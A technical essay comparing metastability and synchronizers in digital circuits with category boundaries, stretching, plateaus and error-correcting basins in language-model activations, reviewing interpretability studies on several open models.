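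The synchronizer therefore delivers a valid bit at a known time, apart from the rare failures measured by the MTBF, but that bit may be either 0 or 1. Either value is usually acceptable, because the input was changing when the flip-flop read it. If a keyboard interrupts a processor, for instance, it makes little difference whether the processor responds after this instruction or the next. The sender must hold its signal steady long enough for the flip-flop to read it at a later tick, so a complete synchronizer includes a return signal that acknowledges receipt.

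An in-between voltage rarely appears at a flip-flop's output, because the inverters between the storage loop and the output turn almost any voltage into a clear 0 or 1. A flip-flop can therefore output a clean 0 while its loop is still metastable, then switch to 1 partway through the cycle. This is why the synchronizer needs its waiting time even when every voltage visible from outside looks valid.

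Ginosar opens with the story of J, an interplanetary spacecraft that passed a year of system tests and then failed. An outside engineer traced the failure to synchronization. The designers had sent one asynchronous signal through two synchronizers in parallel. One settled at 1 and the other at 0, which put the logic into an inconsistent state and switched on too many units at once. The overload destroyed the power supply.

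Both synchronizers can deliver valid bits on time in a case like this, so the MTBF formula doesn't count it as a failure. The problem is also hard to find in simulation. A common check replaces each synchronizer with a block that delays the signal by k or k + 1 cycles at random, but Ginosar says this wouldn't have helped J's designers. Designers can avoid the problem by using one synchronizer and copying its output only after it has settled. Engineers also never branch the wire between the first and second flip-flops, because two circuits reading an undecided voltage can register different bits. A language model's later layers and a monitor can likewise read the same activation in parallel, and no synchronizer settles it first.

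The rule against parallel synchronizers also covers data sent over several wires. Suppose eight wires change from 00110011 to 00110000. If each wire has its own synchronizer, one bit may arrive a cycle before another, and the receiver may read 00110010, a value the sender never sent. Designers instead synchronize a single "data ready" signal and hold the data wires steady until the receiver has read them.

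Voting among several flip-flops doesn't help much either. Suppose five of them sample the same input as it changes. Two may store the old value and two the new one, while the fifth becomes metastable. The majority then depends on the one flip-flop that hasn't settled, so the output of the vote can be metastable as well.

### Circuits that tolerate an undecided bit

Sometimes a circuit doesn't need to wait, because the undecided bit makes no difference to the answer. Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen (2016), in *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, give a way to design for this. They add a third value, M, to 0 and 1. M stands for any signal that may be invalid, such as one that is stuck in the forbidden zone, oscillating or changing late. A gate outputs a definite bit if its definite inputs already fix the answer, and M otherwise:

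- 0 AND M = 0, but 1 AND M = M
- 1 OR M = 1, but 0 OR M = M
- NOT M = M

Real gates support this. A NAND gate with one input at 0 outputs a 1 however bad the signal on its other input is.

M is worse than an unknown bit. If x is an unknown but valid bit, "x OR NOT x" is always 1. If x is M, the expression gives M OR M, which is M, and the physical circuit may output anything. Copies of M can also resolve differently. If a circuit stores M in three registers, one may settle at 0, another at 1, and the third may stay at M.

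A multiplexer shows what the method can do. It has two data inputs, a and b, and a select bit s, and it outputs a when s is 0 and b when s is 1. The standard circuit computes

output = (NOT s AND a) OR (s AND b)

Suppose a and b are both 1. The output should be 1 whichever input the circuit selects, so the value of s ought not to matter. But if s is M,

output = (M AND 1) OR (M AND 1) = M OR M = M

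With s stuck in the middle, neither AND gate is sure to output a 1. Friedrichs and colleagues repair this with one more term:

output = (NOT s AND a) OR (s AND b) OR (a AND b)

Now the third term is 1 whenever a and b are both 1, and M OR M OR 1 = 1. If a and b are both 0, every term is 0. If they differ, the output must still be M because the answer depends on s. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) reports that the improved multiplexer needs two extra gates.

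The standard multiplexer gives the right output at s = 0 and at s = 1 but can still fail between them. Similarly, a trained network might continue a sum with the same numeral when its French coordinate is clearly low and when it is clearly high, but that wouldn't guarantee the same numeral at a value in between, since nobody added a third term to cover it.

Marino's result still applies when metastability is contained, and Friedrichs and colleagues prove a version of it in their own model. If a circuit must give different outputs for two inputs, and one input is changed into the other a bit at a time, with each bit passing through M, then at least one output bit must change, and every output bit that changes also passes through M. This is Lamport's continuity argument with three values in place of a continuous range.

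How a circuit encodes numbers also affects how far metastability spreads. In *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition*, Bund, Lenzen and Medina (2026) simulate an ordinary eight-bit adder that adds 37 to a number that could be 26 or 27 because its last bit is undecided. The sum should be 63 or 64. In binary these are 00111111 and 01000000, which differ in seven places, so seven of the eight output bits become M and the output could settle to any number from 0 to 127. Adding gates can't fix this, because the two correct sums differ in all seven places. The paper proposes a code with a few redundant bits in which consecutive numbers always differ in a single bit. An adder built for that code keeps an uncertainty between two neighbouring numbers from spreading.

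For some functions, the smallest circuit that contains metastability is exponentially larger than the smallest ordinary one. Masking latches can reduce the size needed. A masking latch outputs a fixed bit, say 0, while its loop is metastable, and switches to 1 only if the loop settles at 1. The rest of the circuit then receives a valid signal that may change late.

*Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (Srinivas, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses such latches to respond to sudden drops in a chip's supply voltage. A drop slows the transistors, so the clock has to slow down within a cycle or two to avoid errors. A conventional synchronizer would delay the reading by several cycles, whereas this circuit acts on it immediately. If the reading is borderline and the latch settles late, the timing determines how the extra delay is split between one clock pulse and the next. Any split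 is safe because the voltage was itself borderline. This is the half-chocolate, half-vanilla solution, since the circuit can produce something between a full delay and none. In simulation, masking barely slowed the latch's recovery, raising τ from 106 to 108 ps.

The group then built the circuit on a test chip (Srinivas, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*). They fed it input voltages between 0.5 and 0.6 V, around the point where a 0 turns into a 1, and confirmed that the clock slowed correctly when a drop occurred. But they couldn't measure the voltages inside the latches, so they don't know whether any latch became metastable during the tests.

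## Whether learned categories leave a gap between off and on

In a working chip, the voltage on a randomly chosen wire is nearly always a clear 0 or a clear 1. A language model's French coordinate might have a similar gap between its low and high values. Most of the relevant research measures how far activations move when an input crosses a boundary, not whether such a gap exists.

### Stretching and gaps

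A representation is stretched at a boundary if a small change in the input moves the activation further there than elsewhere. It has a gap if few inputs produce activations in the middle. A logic gate has both, since its transfer curve is steep in the forbidden zone and its settled outputs lie outside it. In a network, one can occur without the other, because

density of activations = density of inputs / amount of stretching

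Suppose a network's French coordinate runs from 0 for passages entirely in English to 1 for passages entirely in French, and passages that are 45% to 55% French occupy the range from 0.25 to 0.75. A tenth of the possible mixtures then takes up half of the coordinate's range, so the boundary is stretched fivefold. If passages are spread evenly from English to French, only a tenth of them fall in this middle half. But if half of all passages are 45% to 55% French, the same stretching leaves the middle as crowded as the ends. And if no passages mix the languages, the middle is empty even without any stretching.

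An empty middle may therefore come from the choice of test inputs, as it may have done for the tight language clusters described earlier.

### Categorical perception

In 1957, Liberman and colleagues played listeners artificial syllables that ran in even steps from "ba" to "da". The listeners could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they could tell apart two "ba" sounds that differed by the same physical amount. This effect, together with an abrupt switch in how people label the sounds, is known as categorical perception. Later experiments found it for musical intervals and for faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton.

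Researchers disagree about how categorical human hearing is. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, attributes the classic result to the demands of the listening task. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they heard a word between "beach" and "peach" and clicked on a picture. Even when they clicked on the beach, they looked more at the peach if the sound was slightly closer to "peach". The listeners gave a discrete answer but kept some of the graded information. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* finds that children's categories become more graded as they grow up.

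For artificial networks, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, give a mathematical reason to expect stretching. They consider a layer of noisy neurons from which a final layer has to work out the category. The best representation minimises

cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] · p(x) dx

Here x is the input's position along a dimension such as the one from "ba" to "da", and p(x) is how often inputs occur there. F_cat(x) measures how quickly the probability of each category changes with x. F_code(x) measures how quickly the neurons' activity changes, relative to their noise. The cost is high where the category probabilities change quickly but the activity doesn't. A network with limited precision should therefore concentrate it near the boundary. Deep inside a category, it does no harm for two inputs to produce almost the same activity.

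Because of the factor p(x), a boundary where no inputs occur adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't favor stretching it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) therefore assume in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that the categories overlap. They also find that the stretching usually peaks slightly to one side of the boundary, towards the more variable category.

One of their toy examples can be used to calculate how much of a gap stretching produces. Two categories have bell-shaped distributions centred at −0.5 and +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Together they form a single broad hump, so inputs at the boundary are as common as any. F_cat is 4 at the boundary and about 1.7 at the centre of each category. If F_code matches F_cat exactly, distances between activations are stretched in proportion to its square root. Dividing the density of inputs by this stretching turns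 the single hump into two, with a dip at the boundary where the density is still 52% of that at the peaks.

Stretching in a trained classifier adds precision for distinguishing borderline inputs, whereas the steep part of a gate's curve moves voltages out of the middle so that later gates never have to distinguish between voltages in the forbidden zone.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction by morphing a handwritten 4 into a 9 and measuring how far a network's activations moved at each step. Before training, the distance was about the same at every step. After training, it peaked where the network's classification changed, and the peak was more pronounced in deeper layers. In a network trained to tell cats from dogs, the early layers' activations changed most when a tongue appeared in the morphed image. In the last hidden layer, the activations changed substantially only at the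 steps between a cat and a dog.

### Numbers around 10 and 100

Those networks learned from labelled categories, but language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, so it is less obvious that they should stretch any particular boundary. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters for stretching where numbers gain a digit.

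Numbers have a smooth baseline to compare against. According to a companion paper, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), models represent size on a roughly logarithmic scale, on which 4 is as far from 8 as 8 is from 16. Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into four sentences, averaged each number's activations over the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. He then compared these distances with two templates:

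smooth: |log a − log b|

stepped: |log a − log b|, plus 1 if a and b are on opposite sides of the boundary

The score for each template was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the template orders all the pairs correctly from closest to furthest. The step size was fixed at 1, so the stepped template couldn't gain an advantage by being fitted to the data. The table shows how much the step raised the correlation, on average, over the 15 to 23 layers per model that Cacioli designated as primary. A negative number means the smooth template was better.

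| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Hot and cold | Where the model put the one-digit/two-digit boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | −0.062 | nowhere |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | +0.268 | −0.038 | nowhere |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.063 | +0.279 | −0.027 | at 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | +0.162 | −0.009 | at 11 or 12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | −0.039 | nowhere |
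| Llama-3-8B-Base | +0.032 | +0.305 | −0.069 | no usable answer |

The stepped template fitted better at every primary layer of every model, at both boundaries. Its advantage was larger at 100, but both templates fitted worse there than at 10. The stepped template's best correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 at 100 and from 0.70 to 0.96 at 10.

When Cacioli placed the step at 15, where the way numbers are written doesn't change, the smooth template was better in all six models. A step at 150 raised the correlation slightly, by 0.012 to 0.042, but this increase might be left over from the effect at 100.

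The stretching was moderate. Going from 9 to 10 moved the activation 1.4 to 2.3 times as far as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. At 15, the ratio was close to 1. The TTL levels given earlier require a buffer's curve to be, on average, at least 1.9 times as steep in the forbidden zone as in either valid range. The ratios are similar, but a single gate produces this steepening, and the next gate can repeat it.

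Cacioli attributes the effect to how numbers are written. Numbers gain a second character at 10, and in four of the six models they also gain a token. Temperatures from −20 to 100 °C showed no step at about 22 °C, where "cold" changes to "hot", but these are vague words, and a sharper distinction in meaning might give a different result. The two Llama models also complicate the explanation, because they encode 9 and 10 as one token each. The format of their input doesn't mark 10 as longer, so they must have learned the difference from how the two numbers are used in text.

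Another control replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". There was no step when the prompt gave no order for the words. When the prompt listed them in order, a small step of 0.004 to 0.017 appeared at the position that corresponded to 10.

Three of the models, Llama-Instruct, Mistral and Phi, had the step in their activations but failed to classify numbers as having one digit or two. Cacioli takes this as evidence that the geometry doesn't depend on explicit knowledge of the category. That may be right, but the multiple-choice format could have caused some of the failures. Mistral's answers depended mostly on the position of the options, and Phi also performed at chance when asked which of two numbers was larger.

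In Llama-Instruct only, Cacioli also tested whether the model uses the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. Pushing activations along it at layer 5 changed the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers by 0.62, compared with 0.009 for a random push of the same size. At layer 16, where the step was much clearer, the same kind of push changed the gap by only 0.018. The layers where the category was easiest to find were therefore not the ones that most affected the answer.

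This experiment shows stretching, but it couldn't have found a gap. The test inputs were whole numbers, so none fell between 9 and 10.

### Reading a feature's histogram

If there is a gap, a histogram of a feature's strength over a lot of text should show one hump near zero, another at a high value and little in between. But a sparse autoencoder may create the gap itself, as with the 32-feature cut-off described earlier. Another common type, the JumpReLU autoencoder, sets a feature to zero whenever its strength is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. With a threshold of 2, the histogram has a spike at zero and nothing between 0 and 2, regardless of how the model's own activations are distributed.

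There is little evidence that the distribution of feature strengths has separate peaks above the threshold. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions that distributions with several peaks are common, especially in early layers, but only as an anecdotal observation.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared distributions more systematically. They plotted how strongly individual neurons and autoencoder features responded to news articles about world affairs, sports, business and science. Each topic's distribution was roughly a bell curve. The four curves coincided for some neurons and were clearly apart for others. They scored this separation from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. The neurons of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.37, and the features of a large autoencoder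 averaged 0.71. For texts labelled by emotion, the averages were only 0.32 and 0.45.

Part of that increase comes from features that respond to a single topic, which score 1 by definition. Two bell curves can also look well separated without leaving much of a gap. If they have equal widths and their centres are four standard deviations apart, the density at the midpoint is still 27% of the density at the peaks. A gate with its threshold at the midpoint would misclassify about 2% of its inputs. Each article also had only one topic label, so a story about a football club's finances counted as either sport or business.

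A feature that looks like a switch may represent one part of a continuous range. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. Each feature was active on one arc and inactive elsewhere, although the circle has no boundaries. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the same circle differently, so the autoencoders created the boundaries.

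### What weak activations mean

Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script feature in 2023 and found that its weak activations were much less specific than its strong ones. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern eight months later in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use.

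The strength of a feature's activation might represent how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example the text is. Either way, a middling activation would indicate a real boundary case. But weak activations might also come from interference between overlapping directions, errors by the autoencoder, or a label that doesn't quite fit the feature. If so, a threshold could remove some of these weak activations without losing much.

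Some of the weakest activations do seem dispensable. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific with little increase in reconstruction error. But reducing every feature to 0 or 1 made the language model's predictions worse in the experiments by Quirke and colleagues described earlier. Quirke and colleagues also show one feature whose activations in the upper seven-tenths of its range occur in the documentation strings of Python code, while its weaker activations occur in unrelated text.

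Quirke and colleagues found that, after further training, binary features, which are either on or off, were better than graded ones for building small classifiers of concepts at three of the four layers they tested. A probe can therefore work well without knowing how strongly each feature is active, even though the model's own predictions depend on those strengths.

When Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove a concept from a model, setting all the relevant neurons to zero usually did more damage to other concepts than suppressing only the activations whose strength was typical of that concept. This is another sign that activation strength matters, since the same neuron can evidently contribute to different concepts at different strengths.

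### Where boundary cases come from

A circuit designer can require every upstream part to send valid levels and can put a synchronizer wherever an outside signal enters. The people who write a language model's input follow no such rules, so the text includes borderline cases, such as sentences that mix languages and descriptions of lukewarm water. More training can't remove all of this ambiguity, because the same text can continue in different ways.

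Neural collapse is the closest thing to a true gap that ordinary training produces. When a classifier trains long enough, the last-layer activations for all the training examples of a class can shrink towards a single point, far from the points for other classes. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the usual conditions for this: few enough classes for the number of dimensions, equal numbers of examples in each class, no ambiguous labels, and training that continues after the network has stopped making errors.

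Predicting the next token meets none of these conditions. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, more than half of the texts open with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The network computes the same activations from these words each time, so the activations can't form separate clusters for texts that continue with a comma and texts that don't.

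The training objective also penalises a network for treating an uncertain next token as nearly certain. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the token that came next. If the network gives the comma its true probability of 75%, the average penalty is 0.56. If it gives the comma 99%, the average penalty is at least 1.16. The best last-layer activation for this opening therefore gives the comma odds of 3 to 1, a graded value that the network has to represent fairly accurately.

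Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on these stories. In larger models trained for longer, the activations that preceded a given next token were less scattered relative to the distance between tokens. So training moves language models towards separate clusters, but ambiguous text prevents the clusters from separating completely. This argument applies to the last layer, where activations determine the prediction directly. An individual feature in an earlier layer could still be close to binary, since the network can combine many such features to produce a graded probability.

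### What would count as a forbidden zone

To show that a network has a forbidden zone, a researcher would have to test many inputs near the boundary and find that few produce intermediate values. These values would have to come from the model's own activations, without an autoencoder's cut-off. The measured direction should also be one that later layers use, which rules out the layers where Cacioli's pushes had almost no effect.

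Finding no activations between "off" and "on" might not be enough to establish a gap, because a network can represent boundary cases elsewhere. A wire has only one voltage, so an undecided bit has to lie between 0 and 1, but an activation has thousands of dimensions, so an undecided case can lie off that line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes, which allow only "true" or "false", often classified the invented statements confidently as one or the other. A probe with three outcomes found a separate signal for "neither". Looking only along the axis from true to false could therefore reveal few intermediate values and miss how the model represents doubtful cases.

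None of these studies demonstrates a forbidden zone in a language model. There is good evidence that networks stretch some boundaries, and some evidence that activations bunch together on either side. Networks forced to use discrete codes have gaps only because their designers put them there.

A direct test for French would use sentences that change from English to French one word at a time, and track the coordinate separately in each sentence. If the coordinate jumped in nearly every sentence, however the languages were mixed, and the activations for mixed sentences didn't move in some other direction, the gap would be a property of the network. Interpolation experiments, in which researchers set an activation between two natural ones, show how later layers respond to an intermediate value. They can't settle whether the network itself leaves a gap, because they don't show whether any text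 would produce that activation.

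## Whether later layers pull a disturbed activation back

An engineer can test how a gate treats an in-between voltage by applying one and measuring the output. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by replacing one of its activations with a blend of two natural ones, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much the output changes.

### A transfer curve for a network

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, start from pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The experiment goes as follows:

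1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call the two vectors A and B.
2. Blend them into A + α(B − A), where α is a number from 0 to 1.
3. Run the model on the first prompt again with the blend in place of A, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Measure the distance d(α) between the final residual stream in this run and in the undisturbed run.
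5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α and plot d(α)/d(1).

The plot is the network's counterpart to a gate's transfer curve. A straight line would mean the layers respond proportionally, as a resistor network does. A curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle would resemble that of a restoring gate.

Dividing by d(1) makes every curve run from 0 to 1, so the average slope is always 1 and a curve with flat ends must be steep in the middle. The plot therefore shows where along the blend the output changes, but not whether the layers enlarge or shrink disturbances overall.

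### Flat regions and a sharp jump

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran a related test on GPT-2 small. They took ten-token passages of web text and rotated the activation after the first layer towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from a random vector with the same average and spread as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

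A 40° rotation moves an activation by about two-thirds of its length, but this isn't directly comparable to a noise margin on a wire, where all of the noise acts on the one voltage that matters. A random push to an activation is spread over many directions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so if the push were in a uniformly random direction, only about 4% of it would typically lie along any particular direction, such as one for French. The random directions in this test had the statistics of real activations, so they overlap more with the directions along which activations vary most than uniformly random ones would.

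Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the plateau reflects error correction. They also warn that there may be a trivial explanation, and that the result might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations no text would produce.

Janiak and colleagues found gate-like curves in newer models. For Qwen2-0.5B, with the "very" and "in" prompts, which lead to different continuations, the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. The difference in score between the two prompts' top tokens changed in a similar way, so the jump corresponds to a change in what the model predicts.

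They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper with training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. In untrained networks the curves were close to straight, so the plateaus don't come from the architecture alone.

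These 1,000 curves are harder to interpret because the experiment replaces the activation only at the last token. Later layers still attend to the other nine tokens of the first passage, so even at α = 1 the model processes a combination of activations that neither passage would produce.

Prompts with similar meanings, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", gave nearly straight curves in Qwen2-0.5B. Janiak and colleagues infer that both activations lie in the same stable region. Without scaling, a stable region should give a flat curve, but when two prompts lead to almost the same output, dividing by d(1) magnifies the small change until it fills the whole axis. A gate's transfer curve would also look straight if one zoomed in on inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 V.

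The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suspect this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. A logic gate can remove all other variation in its input because it only has to preserve one bit, but a language model that removed as much variation from its activations would lose distinctions such as the one between mist and dust.

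The evidence conflicts on Gemma, Google's family of open models. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models and call Gemma a notable exception, but they give no data and don't name the version. Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated activations at an early layer, using 30 five-token prompts, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The two groups used different methods and may have used different versions of Gemma, so settling the disagreement would require running both tests on the same model. The largest models in the two studies' main experiments have 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

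### Depth as settling time

Plateaus form gradually in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Each layer after the interpolation flattens them a little more and sharpens the boundary between them. The number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement has the largest effect on the plateaus, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturb an early layer and measure near the end. When that number is held fixed, plateaus still form late in the model, but early layers sharpen them more.

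To find which part of a layer produces the plateaus, researchers can freeze one kind of block. At every layer, they replace the block's output with its average over all the steps of the interpolation, so that it can no longer respond to the blend. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the attention blocks hardly changes the curves, while freezing the MLP blocks removes the plateaus completely. Attention could also have produced plateaus, because the function that turns its scores into weights between 0 and 1 levels off at both ends. The MLP blocks respond weakly to small changes on the plateaus and strongly at the boundary, so each one's curve is roughly like a shallow version of a gate's.

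*How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) reports a similar difference between early and later layers in a tiny classifier with three hidden layers of eight neurons each. Most of the learning happened in the first layer, and the later layers increased the contrast between the stretched boundary and the regions on either side.

A chain of such layers behaves somewhat like a latch leaving its balance point. Suppose that each layer of GPT-2 Large multiplied a displacement from the boundary by 1.2, measured relative to the distance between the two outcomes. If the blend goes in after the first layer, 35 layers remain, and

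1.2³⁵ ≈ 590

A blend then counts as undecided only if it starts within 0.5/590, or about 0.00085, of the boundary on the scale of α, so the undecided band covers 0.17% of the line from A to B.

By the latch equation, a factor of 1.2 per layer corresponds to 0.18 of the latch's time constant τ, so 35 layers provide about 6.4τ of settling time. The two-flip-flop synchronizer that failed every couple of minutes had 10τ. However, a synchronizer's failure rate also depends on how often its input changes near the clock tick. The network's failure rate would similarly depend on how often ordinary text produces an activation inside the band, which the interpolation experiments don't measure.

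A disturbance that enters later has less time to settle. With 17 layers left, the factor in this illustration is only 22. In Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers, Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves when they inserted the blend after the seventh layer instead of the first, though the curves still had a clear jump.

Real layers don't all stretch a disturbance by the same factor. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured how strongly each layer stretches small disturbances in two small Pythia models, with 6 and 12 layers, at different points in training. Training eventually made every layer stretch them more, even after allowing for the growth of the residual stream. But the directions one layer stretches most aren't the ones the next layer stretches most. If two layers each double a disturbance, but in different directions, no disturbance grows fourfold. Multiplying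 the largest stretch of each layer therefore overestimates how much the whole stack stretches a disturbance.

Each layer also has its own weights, whereas a latch sends the signal around the same loop, with the same balance point every time. The boundary in one layer may not line up with the boundary in the next, so an activation slightly on the French side at layer 10 could still end up on the English side.

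Lamport's continuity argument applies here too. Each layer computes a continuous function of its input, so as α goes from 0 to 1, the final distance passes through every value from 0 to d(1). More layers or a higher gain would narrow the undecided band but couldn't remove it. If each curve is plotted from 50 values of α, neighbouring points are about 0.02 apart, so a band 0.0017 wide would contain a measured point in only about one curve in twelve. The other curves would appear to jump from one side to the other, even though the distance changes continuously.

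### Removing a disturbance or outgrowing it

A gate makes a fresh output from its power supply, so an error in the input voltage disappears unless the gate reproduces it. A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream. If the stream is h + δ, where δ is a disturbance, and f is what the layer adds, the next layer receives

h + δ + f(h + δ)

If δ does not change what the layer adds to the activation, the disturbance passes through at full size. To remove it, the layer has to subtract δ, so that f(h + δ) is about f(h) − δ.

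A plateau could form even if no later layer pulled the disturbed activation back. Suppose A and B start 10 units apart, and the later layers write different things for each until they are 100 units apart. A disturbance of 1 unit has then fallen from 10% of the distance to 1%, although nothing has removed it. For the choice of the next token, this may be as good as restoration. But a probe that reads the original direction in a later layer would still detect the whole disturbance. Curves of relative distance don't distinguish between restoration and this growth in separation.

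Some layers partly cancel what the previous layer added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. In these families, the additions that consecutive layers make to the residual stream have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.) If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart don't oppose each other on average.

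To check that the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the first layer's addition before it reached the second. The second layer opposed the addition more strongly when they doubled it, and often added part of it back when they removed it, especially early in the model. This kind of compensation might explain why Qwen 3.5-2B kept answering in Chinese after Srivastav erased the language coordinate in its early and middle layers.

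They also measured how a layer responds to small disturbances in different directions. A disturbance of size 1 leaves the layer with a size of about 1 + λ, where λ is the layer's response in that direction. A λ of −1 erases the disturbance, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 enlarges it by half. They then looked at the fifty directions in which the earlier layer's addition was largest, which together accounted for a little over 15% of its variance. Where one layer was correcting another, the values of λ for these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. In other pairs of layers, they clustered around 0. A restoring gate also shrinks some disturbances and enlarges others, but its response depends on the voltage rather than on the direction of the disturbance.

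These corrections occur on nearly every token of undisturbed text, so they are probably part of the model's normal computation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might cancel the wrong ones.

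Layer correction also cannot be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has clear plateaus without it. The Phi models lack it too. Where correction does occur, it is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers. Lad et al. (2025), in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that a separate stage at the end suppresses irrelevant features.

There is also evidence that artificial activations move towards natural ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial activations into Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made some by shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations, which preserves each coordinate's average and spread. Real activations generally get somewhat longer at each layer, but the shuffled ones got shorter at many layers. A layer can shorten an activation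 only by adding a vector that partly opposes it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After passing through more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at close to the natural rate.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the layers move artificial activations into more natural regions. The rate of growth is indirect evidence for this, since a vector could grow at a natural rate without being near a natural activation. Even if the conclusion is right, the layers aren't doing what a gate does when it returns a disturbed 0 to 0, because the shuffled activations didn't come from any text and so had no correct state to return to.

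In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested whether a disturbed activation returns to its usual path. They recorded how Llama 3.1 8B's activation moved from layer to layer on a single prompt, then shifted it to other points in the plane in which activations vary most. After shifts at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activation tended to return towards its usual path. After shifts at layer 0, it often ended up far from that path, and after shifts at layer 31, close to the end, it recovered even less.

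The failure at layer 31 is unsurprising because hardly any layers remained. The poor recovery from layer 0 is more surprising, because in GPT-2 Large the earliest disturbances produce the flattest plateaus. Some of the shifts may have been large enough to carry the activation across a boundary, in which case later layers would move it further from its original value. The test also covered only two of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

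### Settling on the wrong side

The same Llama model also has a structure like the French coordinate, but with more than two stable regions. Finlayson and colleagues took activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles and measured how much layers 16 to 19 stretch the space around each activation. They found three regions of low stretching, separated by ridges of high stretching. Each language's activations lay in a different region, and the English region was the largest.

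They then moved activations along the line from English to Chinese, with the preceding text removed to limit what attention could contribute. Activations led to English tokens in one region and Chinese tokens in the other.

If steering works by moving an activation from one region to the other, a push that lands in the middle of the Chinese region should work better than a push of fixed size. Finlayson and colleagues compared the two on English web text. The best fixed push, tuned on Wikipedia articles, left 8.2% of next tokens in a script other than Chinese. Sizing the push for each activation so that it landed in the middle of the region reduced this to 6.6%. Searching for the best size for each activation reduced it further, to 3.9%. The gain from using the regions is modest, but it is better evidence than the maps alone that the regions affect what the model writes.

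According to *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), the layers of models such as Llama 3.1 also draw differently worded prompts about one subject, such as the Python programming language, into the same part of activation space. If so, the model's representation of the subject would stay stable when the wording changes, but a prompt close to two subjects could be drawn towards the wrong one.

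Restoring gates preserve a wrong bit as well as a right one, and models may do something similar with wrong answers. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) tests how often changing a model's activations at a single step turns a correct answer into a false one, and how often it does the reverse. At layer 20, the change turned correct answers false 58% to 67% of the time, whichever step it was made at. The reverse change corrected false answers at most 29% of the time, compared with a baseline of 10%. The paper therefore describes false answers as having a wide basin and correct answers as easily disturbed.

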